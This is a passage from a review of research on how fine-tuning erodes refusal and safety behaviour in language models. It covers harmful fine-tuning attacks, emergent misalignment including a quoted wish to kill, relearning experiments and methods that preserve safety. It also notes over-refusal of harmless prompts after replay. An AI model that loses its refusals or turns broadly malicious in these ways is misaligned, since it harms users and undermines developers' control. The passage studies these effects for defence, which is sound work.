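Here $P_k$ keeps only the part of the update that lies in the top $k$ directions. If fine-tuning mostly reversed the alignment update, these directions should contain a much larger share of the fine-tuning update than a random subspace of the same size. For both the math problems and the harmful answers, the share was about the same as for a random subspace. This is evidence against the simplest form of reversal, in which fine-tuning mainly subtracts the alignment update from the weights.

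The measure is also coarse, since it did not distinguish training on harmful answers, which pushes directly against refusal, from training on mathematics. An update can remove refusal even when most of its length comes from other changes. Because it squares lengths, the measure gives a step further along the alignment update the same score as an equal step back.

Ponkshe and colleagues then tested how much the directions affect behavior. They kept only the part of an update that lay in a given subspace, added it to the aligned model, and measured accuracy on school math problems or the harmfulness of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The table, calculated from their published scores, shows how much of the update's full effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions.

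| Model | Math gain, top alignment directions | Math gain, random directions | Rise in harmfulness, top alignment directions | Rise in harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect general sensitivity and not safety. In the table, however, the top directions had a larger advantage over random ones for harmfulness than for mathematics in all five models. They preserved roughly 20 to 30 percentage points more of the harmfulness in each model, but for mathematics they did worse than random directions in Qwen2.5-7B.

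This difference might mean that harmful training works through the alignment directions more than math training does. But the math gains were only 7 to 23 points, so rounding affects the percentages, and harmful data train the model against refusing under every account. Harmfulness scores for the math-trained models would be more informative, because they would show whether harmless training damages safety through these directions.

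The team also tried to remove harm from a finished update. They trained models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update that lay in the top alignment directions. Harmfulness and math performance fell together, whereas harmfulness would have fallen faster if the harm had been concentrated in those directions. Deleting the top directions reduced math performance more than deleting random ones did, but it did not reduce harmfulness more.

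That seems to contradict the blocking experiment, which reduced harmfulness with little loss in task performance. Timing may be the most important difference between the two interventions. A model that cannot move in a certain direction during training can learn the task another way, but if researchers delete that part of the update afterward, the model loses whatever it learned through that part. The blocking experiment also worked on activations instead of weights, and it targeted a single direction defined by the model's history rather than a large set.

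In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. Their overlap score is 1 when two sets of directions span the same space and 0 when they are at right angles. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The math and harmful updates overlapped most, and the harmful and alignment updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. If refusal had its own region of the weights, training that adds refusal and training that removes it should both have changed that region.

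When the test was repeated on pretrained models that had then been trained only on safe answers, the math update overlapped with the safety update more than the harmful update did. This fits the interference explanation, because a math task that changes the same directions as safety training could damage safety without any harmful content.

These comparisons have weaknesses too. The math and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same training settings, so they may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their content. The models trained on safe answers were also not very safe. The Llama-2-7B version scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the pretrained model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model, so its safety update contained little of the refusal behavior that later fine-tuning removes. However, the results held for a small Llama model that the team trained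 for safety with DPO.

Activations gave a similar result. The researchers ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the resulting activations. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for math. However, the main directions are those along which activations vary most, and much of that variation probably reflects topic and format. A direction that accounts for very little of the variation could still determine whether a model refuses.

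Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing a single direction in a given model's activations can switch refusal on or off. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable set of directions belongs to safety alone and that developers can protect it without affecting anything else. A skill can be highly sensitive to a few directions, as the alignment-collapse theorem assumes, even if other skills use the same directions.

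The absence of a separate region for refusal makes interference more plausible, but it doesn't rule out targeted reversal. Reversal only requires the new training to work against refusal, which it could do by changing weights that refusal shares with many other skills.

### Neurons shared by refusal and mathematics

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mechanisms at the level of single neurons. They fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics and measured the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully. Training on GSM8K, whose problems come with worked solutions, raised that share by about 5 percentage points on average. The share hardly changed in a control experiment where the models saw the same kind of text but only had to copy information from it.

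So learning to reason through the math problems apparently damaged safety, while exposure to math text alone did not. However, the control only required copying, which is easy to learn, so it probably changed the weights less. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When the training solutions took shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, harmful answers rose by an average of 12.9 points in the four models with a standard design. When the solutions were rewritten to avoid the shortcuts, harmful answers fell by 2.9 points.

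To find neurons involved in refusal, Yan and colleagues paired each harmful request with a reworded version that made refusal more likely. They selected the neurons that were more active on the reworded version and then silenced them by setting their output to zero:

| Neurons silenced | Change in harmful answers | Change in math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-related | +13.3% | −18.2% |
| Same number at random | −2.2% | −7.3% |

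Silencing the neurons associated with refusal hurt mathematics more than silencing random neurons did, which supports the idea that refusal and mathematics share neurons. But the overlap may not be specific to mathematics, because choosing neurons by how active they become may select ones that many skills need. Measuring translation or ordinary conversation after the same intervention would show whether those skills suffer too.

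Yan and colleagues also used these neurons to predict the loss of safety during training. They measured how much the neurons' activity shrank on harmful requests, $\delta^-_{\text{safe}}$, and how much it grew on math problems, $\delta^+_{\text{math}}$. They combined the two into a score called the reciprocal activation shift:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta^-_{\text{safe}}\,\delta^+_{\text{math}}}{\delta^-_{\text{safe}} + \delta^+_{\text{math}}}$$

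This score is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both numbers are high. Values of 4 and 4 give 4, while 7 and 1 give 1.75. The table shows how strongly this score and some alternatives correlated with the change in harmful answers over eight checkpoints of GSM8K training.

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, refusal-related neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
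| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Change in output probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |
| Growth on mathematics alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests alone | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

The refusal-related neurons predicted the damage much better than random neurons did, as expected if interference caused it. If both sets had predicted it equally well, that would have suggested that the damage came from general change in the network. But with only eight checkpoints, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The correlation for Qwen3-4B is clearly above that threshold, those for two models are right at it, and the one for Phi-3.5-Mini is far below it.

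Most of the predictive power came from the growth on mathematics, which alone averaged 0.54, while shrinkage on harmful requests averaged only 0.08. The data therefore fit the idea that a new task takes over neurons that refusal also uses, but they give little support to the more specific idea that math activity replaces safety activity.

This competition counts as forgetting under the mechanism-based definition, although Yan and colleagues present it as going beyond the usual view of catastrophic forgetting. Their work gives the most concrete account of how math training could weaken refusal by accident, but it does not show whether refusal weakens more than other skills that use those neurons.

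### Emergent misalignment as eroded alignment

Training on a narrow set of bad data can cause broad misbehavior, called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusal. A model that stops refusing complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned one may suggest a crime to someone who asked a harmless question. The cause of emergent misalignment is still disputed. If it were a return to pretrained behavior, emergent misalignment and the loss of refusal could be parts of one general reversion.

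Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues for this explanation. Jan Betley and colleagues had reported that models trained to write code with security flaws began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after training on insecure code.

One comparison used a harmful reply in which the assistant wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned model gave this reply a low probability, while the pretrained and insecure-code models gave it much higher and very similar probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model strongly favored continuations such as "help", while the other two spread probability over more words, including "control" and "erase". Giordani reports that the pattern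 holds more widely. It would have been evidence against erosion if the insecure-code model had favored replies that were unlikely under the pretrained model.

Giordani also measured activations on insecure code. He subtracted the pretrained model's average activations from the instruction-tuned model's to get an "alignment direction" for each layer. In the early layers, the insecure-code model was close to the instruction-tuned model along this direction, but in deeper layers it moved toward the pretrained model.

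This is movement back along a direction that combines everything instruction tuning changed, so it cannot isolate safety. The measurement also used the kind of code the model had just been trained on, and that training alone might make the model respond to such code more like the pretrained model does. Projecting onto one direction also hides changes in other directions. If the pretrained model is at (0, 0), the instruction-tuned model is at (1, 0), and the insecure-code model is at (0.5, 3), the projection places the insecure-code model halfway between the other two, even though it is far from both.

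Another experiment compared two datasets with the same insecure code in the answers, one of which had prompts that explained an educational purpose. Betley and colleagues had found that the educational dataset did not cause broad misalignment. In the instruction-tuned model, gradients from the two datasets were often at right angles or opposed. Giordani takes this as a sign that the model responds to the intent behind a request and that harmful intent can reverse alignment.

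The opposition could partly come from the calculation, because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. If that mean was the average over both datasets, the subtraction would create opposition by itself. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Even if the two datasets' gradients do oppose each other, that does not show that either gradient points back toward the pretrained model.

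In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned and pretrained models question by question. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on several kinds of narrow data, such as insecure code and risky financial advice, and scored how harmless the answers were. On 320 questions about harmful topics, all seven misaligned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained model. On 1,414 everyday questions, three of five misaligned models did.

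A fine-tuned model could partially return to its pretrained behavior and still score differently from the pretrained model. But if the instruction-tuned model answers nearly every question safely, a partial return should make the fine-tuned model least safe on the same questions as the pretrained model, so their scores should be strongly correlated. The average correlation was only about 0.30 on both sets of questions, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores. Some of that 9% may only reflect questions that tend to draw harmful answers from any model.

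The pattern of misbehavior also depended on the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning had only returned models to their pretrained state, the pattern would have been nearly the same every time. Erosion may still contribute, but the new data clearly have their own effect.

### Models with no refusal training to lose

Another test of the erosion account is to fine-tune a model that never learned to refuse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The model's developers had removed safety-related requests and refusals from its post-training data and then trained it to answer every request.

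Before fine-tuning, this model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on 44 test prompts, in a few narrow areas. The researchers then trained it on insecure code or on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. It became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o did. Losing refusal training therefore cannot be necessary for emergent misalignment.

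This test does not rule out general reversion, because the helpful-only model had still been post-trained to act as a helpful assistant, and training on bad advice could have weakened that behavior. However, training on *correct* advice in the same fields did not make either version misaligned. If further training of any kind pulled a model back toward pretraining, correct advice should have had some of the same effect, so the content of the bad advice must matter.

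Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so safety training gave some protection in that setting. The helpful-only version still refused some requests, so it was not a perfect control. The team suggests that a model's starting behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it writes itself.

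The researchers also looked for what the misaligned models had in common, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each active on a recognizable kind of text. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Because changing the feature changed the models' behavior, its activity is more than a marker of misalignment.

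This finding does not fit a simple loss of restraint, but it does not show that fine-tuning created a new character. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining data, so the feature corresponds to something GPT-4o could already represent. They also ranked features by how much their activity increased, which would miss any features that became less active.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* tracked which features strengthened and which weakened in four models. Misaligned training strengthened features for jailbreak requests, mockery, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, responding to people in crisis, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. Refusal declined along with other assistant behaviors, which fits general reversion better than a loss limited to refusal. However, the growth of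 mockery and manipulation suggests that the harmful data also had an effect of its own.

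## Experiments on how quickly lost safety returns

Suppose a model fine-tuned as a math tutor no longer refuses to explain how to forge a prescription, and its developer retrains it on refusals. If the model reaches its old refusal rate in fewer steps than it needed the first time, some of the original safety training must have survived. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus applied the same logic to his own memory in the 1880s by measuring how much time he saved when relearning lists of syllables he had once memorized.

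If a model first learned to refuse in $N_{\text{first}}$ steps and relearned in $N_{\text{again}}$ steps, its relearning advantage is $1 - N_{\text{again}}/N_{\text{first}}$. A model that needed 400 steps the first time and 100 the second has an advantage of 75%. An advantage near zero would suggest that fine-tuning had erased or completely reversed the safety training.

If a fine-tuned model relearns to refuse much faster than a model without safety training, its safety training wasn't completely erased, but the loss of refusals could still be due to either forgetting or partial reversal. Suppose a model refuses when $x + y$ is at least 0.5, and safety training raised $x$ from 0 to 1 while $y$ stayed at 0. The model stops refusing if partial reversal lowers $x$ to 0.4, or if it forgets because training on a new task lowers $y$ to −0.6 and leaves $x$ at 1. In both cases the total is 0.4,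 so the model needs to gain only 0.1 to refuse again, whereas a model without safety training would need to gain 0.5.

The starting points also have to match, but two models that almost never refuse may not be equally far from refusing. Suppose refusal depends on a normally distributed internal score, as in the earlier example. If the average score is 3 standard deviations below the threshold in one model and 5 below it in another, both refuse almost no requests. But if retraining then raises every score by 3 standard deviations, the first model refuses 50% of requests and the second about 2%. Matching models at a refusal rate well away from 0% and 100% is safer.

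### Training, reversal and re-exposure

Huang and colleagues ran the most careful test of this kind. They trained models toward a goal, then away from it, and then again on the data from the first stage.

To match the starting points, the researchers looked for the step in the second stage when each model's behavior returned to its level before the first stage. They tested the models every 128 steps to find the right interval, then tested every step within it. The chosen version had to be within 0.5 percentage points of the original level for safety and sentiment. For emergent misalignment they allowed 3 points, because that test has only 44 prompts.

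The true rates match less closely than those limits suggest, because a rate near 50% measured on 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. But this noise shouldn't systematically favor models with longer first training, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

Models trained longer in the first stage regained the behavior faster in the third. This happened with safe answers, bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews. The misalignment result is worrying for developers because models repaired with good advice misbehaved broadly again after only a few training steps on bad advice. A model that passes a behavioral test can therefore still be unusually easy to corrupt.

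The film reviews serve as a control. A preference for cheerful or gloomy reviews also returned quickly, which suggests that brief fine-tuning leaves a trace whatever its content. If only safety had returned quickly, that might have suggested that models store safety behavior in an especially durable form. The researchers ran the review experiment in both directions, so a pretrained preference for one tone can't explain the result. However, the learning rate for reviews was twice the rate for safety, and the two tests use different measures, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety returned faster than sentiment.

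### The trace left by earlier training

The models also differed in ways their behavior didn't reveal. In the run described earlier, longer safety training made the safe answers more probable even after the safety rate had returned to its original level. The table adds the other kinds of data and shows the average log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B over three runs (closer to zero is more probable).

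| First-stage data | No first or second stage | 128 steps of first stage | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Bad advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and the later reversal, a typical token of the safe answers was about 40% more likely than in the original model. A typical token of the reviews was about 14% more likely.

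Part of that difference may come from the second stage. A model trained on negative reviews also learns how film reviews are written, which makes positive reviews more predictable too. The original model in the first column had no such training. Comparing 128 steps with 1,024 steps largely avoids this problem and gives a smaller trace of about 11% per token for safe answers and 2% for reviews. The bad-advice results don't rise steadily. The team also measured the probabilities on answers the models had trained on, so some of the trace may be memory of those answers' wording or style.

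A trace of this kind could still speed up relearning. Suppose two models answer safely 10% of the time, and each spreads its unsafe answers evenly over four replies. The first model's safe answer is always the reply in the training data. The second spreads its safe answers over four replies, only one of which is in the data. In the single-token version of the theory by Huang and colleagues, one small training step raises the first model's safety rate 2.5 times as much as the second's.

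A complete return to the pretrained state would have removed the trace, but either a partial return or interference could have left it. The safety experiment also used directly opposing data to remove safety, so its results may not apply to recovery after benign fine-tuning.

### Lost knowledge and lost task alignment

Zheng and colleagues call it "spurious forgetting" when a model gets worse at an old task but still has the knowledge the task requires. They describe task performance as a combination of knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of request. Task alignment need not involve safety. For refusal, the knowledge might be that forging a prescription is a crime, and the task alignment would be the habit of declining to help with crimes.

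Their safety example is Llama-2-7B-Chat, which lost its safety behavior after training on ten obedient conversations and quickly recovered it after training on ten refusals. They argue that ten conversations could hardly have erased what the model learned from more than 100,000 safety examples. That is plausible, but the recovery alone doesn't prove it. The same model generated the refusals before it was damaged, so the retraining data closely matched its old wording. The experiment also had no comparison with a model that never had safety training.

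The experiment with invented people is better evidence that knowledge survived, because the model recovered facts that weren't in the retraining data. There is no exact equivalent for refusal, because a model can pass a test of harmful requests by refusing everything. A closer equivalent would be to retrain a model on a few refusals, then test whether it declines to forge a prescription but still explains how pharmacists spot forgeries.

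The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in a row, including coding, mathematics and questions about specialist subjects. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero, then rose again while the model was learning a different task, without any retraining on the earlier one.

Zheng and colleagues describe the first 150 steps on the new questions about invented people as undoing the earlier training. But the direction of this change varied across ten trials, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.4. Exact reversal along a single path should have given much more similar directions, so the early steps probably combined a shared change with others that differed between trials.

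### Recovery from a handful of refusals

Refusal can return after very little retraining. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, retraining on 10 safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the number to one. From 256 candidates, they selected a question about bypassing system security checks, paired with a short refusal, and trained damaged models on it for ten epochs. The table gives attack success rates for models damaged with 100 harmful examples:

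| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmful fine-tuning | After retraining on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Training on the same refusal example brought each model back to roughly its starting level, or slightly below it. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for Mistral to remain the least safe and Llama the safest. This suggests that the example reactivated what each model had learned before, although the models may differ in how readily they generalize from one example.

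The repaired models hadn't simply learned to refuse everything, since they kept almost all of their gains on the new tasks. In a separate test of general conversation, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 7.16 both before fine-tuning and after the repair. But these tests consist mostly of ordinary requests, so they might not show whether the models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Guo and colleagues checked whether a model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples still had any safety behavior internally. They used a logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token probabilities as though that layer were the last. On harmful prompts, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher, outweighing it.

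Two of their other results are weaker evidence than they seem. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the difference between the signals for refusal and compliance. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them is close to copying the answer. The researchers also made the damaged models begin their answers with an apology, which cut one model's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without retraining. Qi, Panda and colleagues had found a similar drop in the pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training to preserve.

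### The cost of realignment

Restoring safety is sometimes much harder. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six training methods to remove safety from four models, then restored it in two of them. With LoRA, training on 13 harmful examples, one for each category of harm, made every model except Gemma 2 much less safe. With all 390 examples, Llama-3.1's share of unsafe answers rose from 35% to 74%.

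The team then tried to repair Llama with 500 examples from hh-rlhf, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is preferable to the other. Four of the methods, including LoRA, reduced the share of unsafe answers by at most 20 percentage points in the models damaged with LoRA or two of its variants. A second collection, safe-rlhf, worked better, but the team used nearly twice as many examples from it (950).

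DPO usually restored the most safety, except in models damaged with LoRA or its memory-saving variant, QLoRA. But it took more computing time than the other methods and often lowered Llama's general scores. In the largest loss reported in detail, a LoRA repair lowered Llama's average on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense from 77.5 to 55.8. The researchers attribute much of this loss to poorer instruction following. Realignment also made Gemma 2 less safe in some cases where the original attack had barely affected it.

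The data probably explains much of the contrast with recovery from a single refusal. The preferred answer in a public preference dataset only has to be better than the rejected one, so it may not be a refusal. In a later experiment, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in their own harmful dataset, which trained the model to prefer refusals. This restored Llama's safety behavior better than either public dataset did. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that little safety training survived, because the retraining data may be poorly suited to bringing it back.

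That later experiment removed and restored Llama's safety five times using odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and favor it over the rejected one. With the safe-rlhf dataset, each attack tended to do less damage than the last, but each repair left the model less safe than the one before. General ability declined modestly. With the hh-rlhf dataset, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers from 74% to 63%, but in later rounds the share settled near 77%, and neither attacks nor repairs changed it much.

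These shrinking effects can be consistent with faster relearning because the experiments measured different things. Huang and colleagues measured how quickly models changed from matched starting points, while the repeated rounds show where models ended after a fixed amount of training. Traces of both safe and unsafe training could build up over the rounds.

Repeated attacks and repairs weren't reversible even when they used the same question and answer pairs. This is not strong evidence against targeted reversal, because ORPO isn't symmetrical. It trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, which are harmful text in an attack and refusals when the labels are swapped for a repair, so the second change needn't be the exact opposite of the first.

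The training method may also affect how much of the refusal mechanism survives. Zhang and colleagues applied a logit lens to Gemma 2 as it processed one harmful question. After LoRA training, words such as "sorry" still appeared in the later layers. After ORPO, words related to the harmful act replaced them from layer 30 onward. This result comes from only one question, but it suggests that the refusal signal, which survived in the benign experiment by Guo and colleagues, may not survive every harmful attack.

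### The shape of the loss on harmful inputs

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning preserves the geometry of a model's loss on harmful content. They conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behaviors to less influential parts of the parameter space without erasing them.

The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and compared the loss on each test example before and after. On 330 harmful instructions, the correlation between the two sets of losses was between 0.85 and 0.995. On data about code, medicine and reading comprehension, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

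They also changed Llama's weights slightly in two directions and mapped the loss over a 20-by-20 grid. To compare the curvature of two maps, they calculated

$$\text{structural difference} = \big(1 - |\text{correlation of the two curvature maps}|\big) \times 100\%$$

Fine-tuning produced a difference of 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions.

The correlation can be high even when a model has become much less safe. Suppose three harmful answers have losses of 7, 8 and 9 before fine-tuning and 1, 2 and 3 afterward. The model has become far more likely to give all three, but the correlation between the losses before and after is exactly 1. Loss also measures how predictable a text is, not whether the model would refuse. Since the harmful test set consists of instructions, the results may partly reflect how predictable the requests are.

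Bach and colleagues' use of correlation may also explain why their results appear to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, who found that benign fine-tuning made the safety loss 11.2 times as sharp in one part of the final layer. Correlation ignores uniform scaling, so the structural difference would be zero if curvature increased by the same factor everywhere on the grid. The two teams also used different texts, and Guo and colleagues measured curvature on refusals. The results of Bach and colleagues are therefore compatible with surviving safety behavior but don't establish it, and they fit both interference and partial reversal.

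### Whether other skills return with refusal

No known study directly measures whether other lost post-training skills return when a model relearns to refuse. The answer could help separate general reversion from the other two accounts:

- Under catastrophic forgetting, retraining on refusals should restore another skill only if the two share weights that the retraining repairs.
- Under targeted reversal, the other skills were largely intact all along, so there should be little to restore.
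- Under general reversion, the same retraining might move the model back toward its whole post-trained state, which would restore instruction following and chat style too.

The nearest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained two versions of Llama-3.1 on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Their scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 35.9 and 35.5 points, and recovered by only 2.1 and 0.5 points when the researchers restored the models' refusals. The second version's reading-comprehension score fell by another 10.6 points. Refusal can therefore return while most of the other damage remains. But these tests rely heavily on abilities from pretraining, so general reversion doesn't clearly predict that the scores would recover.

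*Safety at One Shot* can't answer the question either. An experiment can show whether a skill returns only if the skill was first lost, and the general conversation scores in that paper had hardly fallen. The largest drop in general ability in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* is no better as a test, because the attack had left that model's average score slightly above the original.

An experiment could use the model proposed earlier, which refuses requests about crimes, refuses requests about chess and begins gardening answers with a fixed sentence. Researchers would fine-tune it on neutral data until all three behaviors had weakened, then retrain it only on refusals about crimes. If only those refusals returned, that would be evidence against general reversion. If the chess refusals also returned but the gardening sentence didn't, the retraining had probably restored a general habit of refusing.

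The return of all three would support general reversion only if the researchers also retrained a second copy on ordinary conversations in the same format, because Zheng and colleagues saw skills rebound during training on other tasks. If the gardening sentence returned in that copy too, the refusals could not have caused its return.

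## Experiments with remedies for forgetting

Retraining can restore lost refusals, but developers would rather not lose them, so several teams have tried methods designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Some of these preserve safety very well. However, most of the methods should work just as well against a targeted reversal, so their success doesn't show that the loss was forgetting.

### Penalties, replay and distillation

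To protect safety with elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changing important weights, developers estimate each weight's importance from safety data.

Replay mixes examples of the old task into the new training data. When the goal is to preserve safety behavior, these examples are usually harmful requests paired with refusals, often alongside similar but harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

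Distillation trains a model to match the outputs of a "teacher", which in this case is the same model before fine-tuning. The model can match its teacher on the new task's prompts or on stored prompts from the old task. Replay and distillation fit into one loss function:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r\big)$$

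CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss. $X$ and $Y$ are the new task's prompts and answers, and $X_r$ and $Y_r$ are the replayed ones. $Z_r$ holds the teacher's logits for the replayed answers, and MSE is the mean squared difference between those logits and the model's own. The coefficient $\beta$ weights the supervised examples, and $\alpha$ weights distillation.

Before the first training step, the model is identical to its teacher, so the distillation term and its gradient are both zero. The supervised term already pushes the model toward refusal unless it is certain to give the stored answer. If a model originally refuses a replayed request half the time and fine-tuning lowers that rate to 20%, distillation pulls it back only toward 50%, while supervised examples push it toward 100%.

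### Six methods compared

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained a pretrained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or Python code. The attack success rates below are averages over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | Attack success, mathematics | Attack success, reviews | Attack success, code | Math problems solved | Code problems solved |
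|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| Learning without forgetting (distillation on the new task's prompts) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Dark experience replay (distillation on stored safety prompts) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning (replay with an added unlearning step) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 20.1% |
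| A-GEM (gradient projection) | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| MagMax (merging weights after training) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 14.6% |

The results for A-GEM are the most revealing, because it uses safety examples without training on them. When the task gradient opposes the gradient on stored safety examples, A-GEM removes the opposing part:

$$g_{\text{task}} \leftarrow g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

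The corrected gradient is perpendicular to $g_{\text{safe}}$, so a small step leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged. A-GEM prevents damage without teaching more refusal, and it kept the attack success rate at 0.9% when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics. But the projection removes any component that opposes $g_{\text{safe}}$, whether it comes from accidental interference or from training that rewards compliance.

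Learning without forgetting also did well on clean data, without any safety examples. The version Alssum and colleagues used trains the model to keep its final internal state close to the teacher's on the customer's prompts. This limits how much the model changes, which should help under all three accounts.

The failure of elastic weight consolidation on mathematics is also weak evidence against forgetting. The method estimates the importance of each weight separately, so it misses weights that matter only in combination, and its success depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

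The team also replaced 10% of the fine-tuning data with harmful requests and compliant answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data led to attack success rates of 76.7% to 86.9%. Dark experience replay kept the rates between 1.7% and 5.9%, and A-GEM kept them between 6.8% and 16.6%. The published rates for learning without forgetting match its clean-data rates to the decimal on all three tasks. Separate runs would be very unlikely to match so closely, so there may be a copying error. At 20% harmful data, the rate for learning without forgetting on mathematics rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for dark experience replay.

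However, models trained with dark experience replay refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. In the runs with 10% harmful data, they refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of these requests, compared with about 1% for models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Six task orders

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado fine-tuned models on three tasks in a row: completing Python code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. Unlike Ung and colleagues in their earlier experiment, they started with assistants that already refused harmful requests, and they tried all six orders of the tasks.

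Without any remedy, the attack success rate on 240 harmful prompts rose in every task order. The average final rate was 68.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, up from 52.1%, and 33.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, up from 5.8%. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, and both models had their highest rates when science questions came last. The damage didn't require a variety of tasks, since training on three batches of code also raised the rate by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

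The science questions raised Llama's attack success rate by only 4.6 points when they came first, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points in the two orders that put them last. Earlier tasks may have moved the model to a point where further training did more damage, but much of the difference may come from using attack success to measure damage. If refusal depends on a normally distributed internal score, as in the earlier examples, the rise from 5.8% to 10.4% is a shift of about 0.31 standard deviations, nearly the same as the 0.34 for the rise from 30.4% to 43.3%. Only the rise from 30.4% to 52.1%, a shift of 0.57, suggests substantially more damage.

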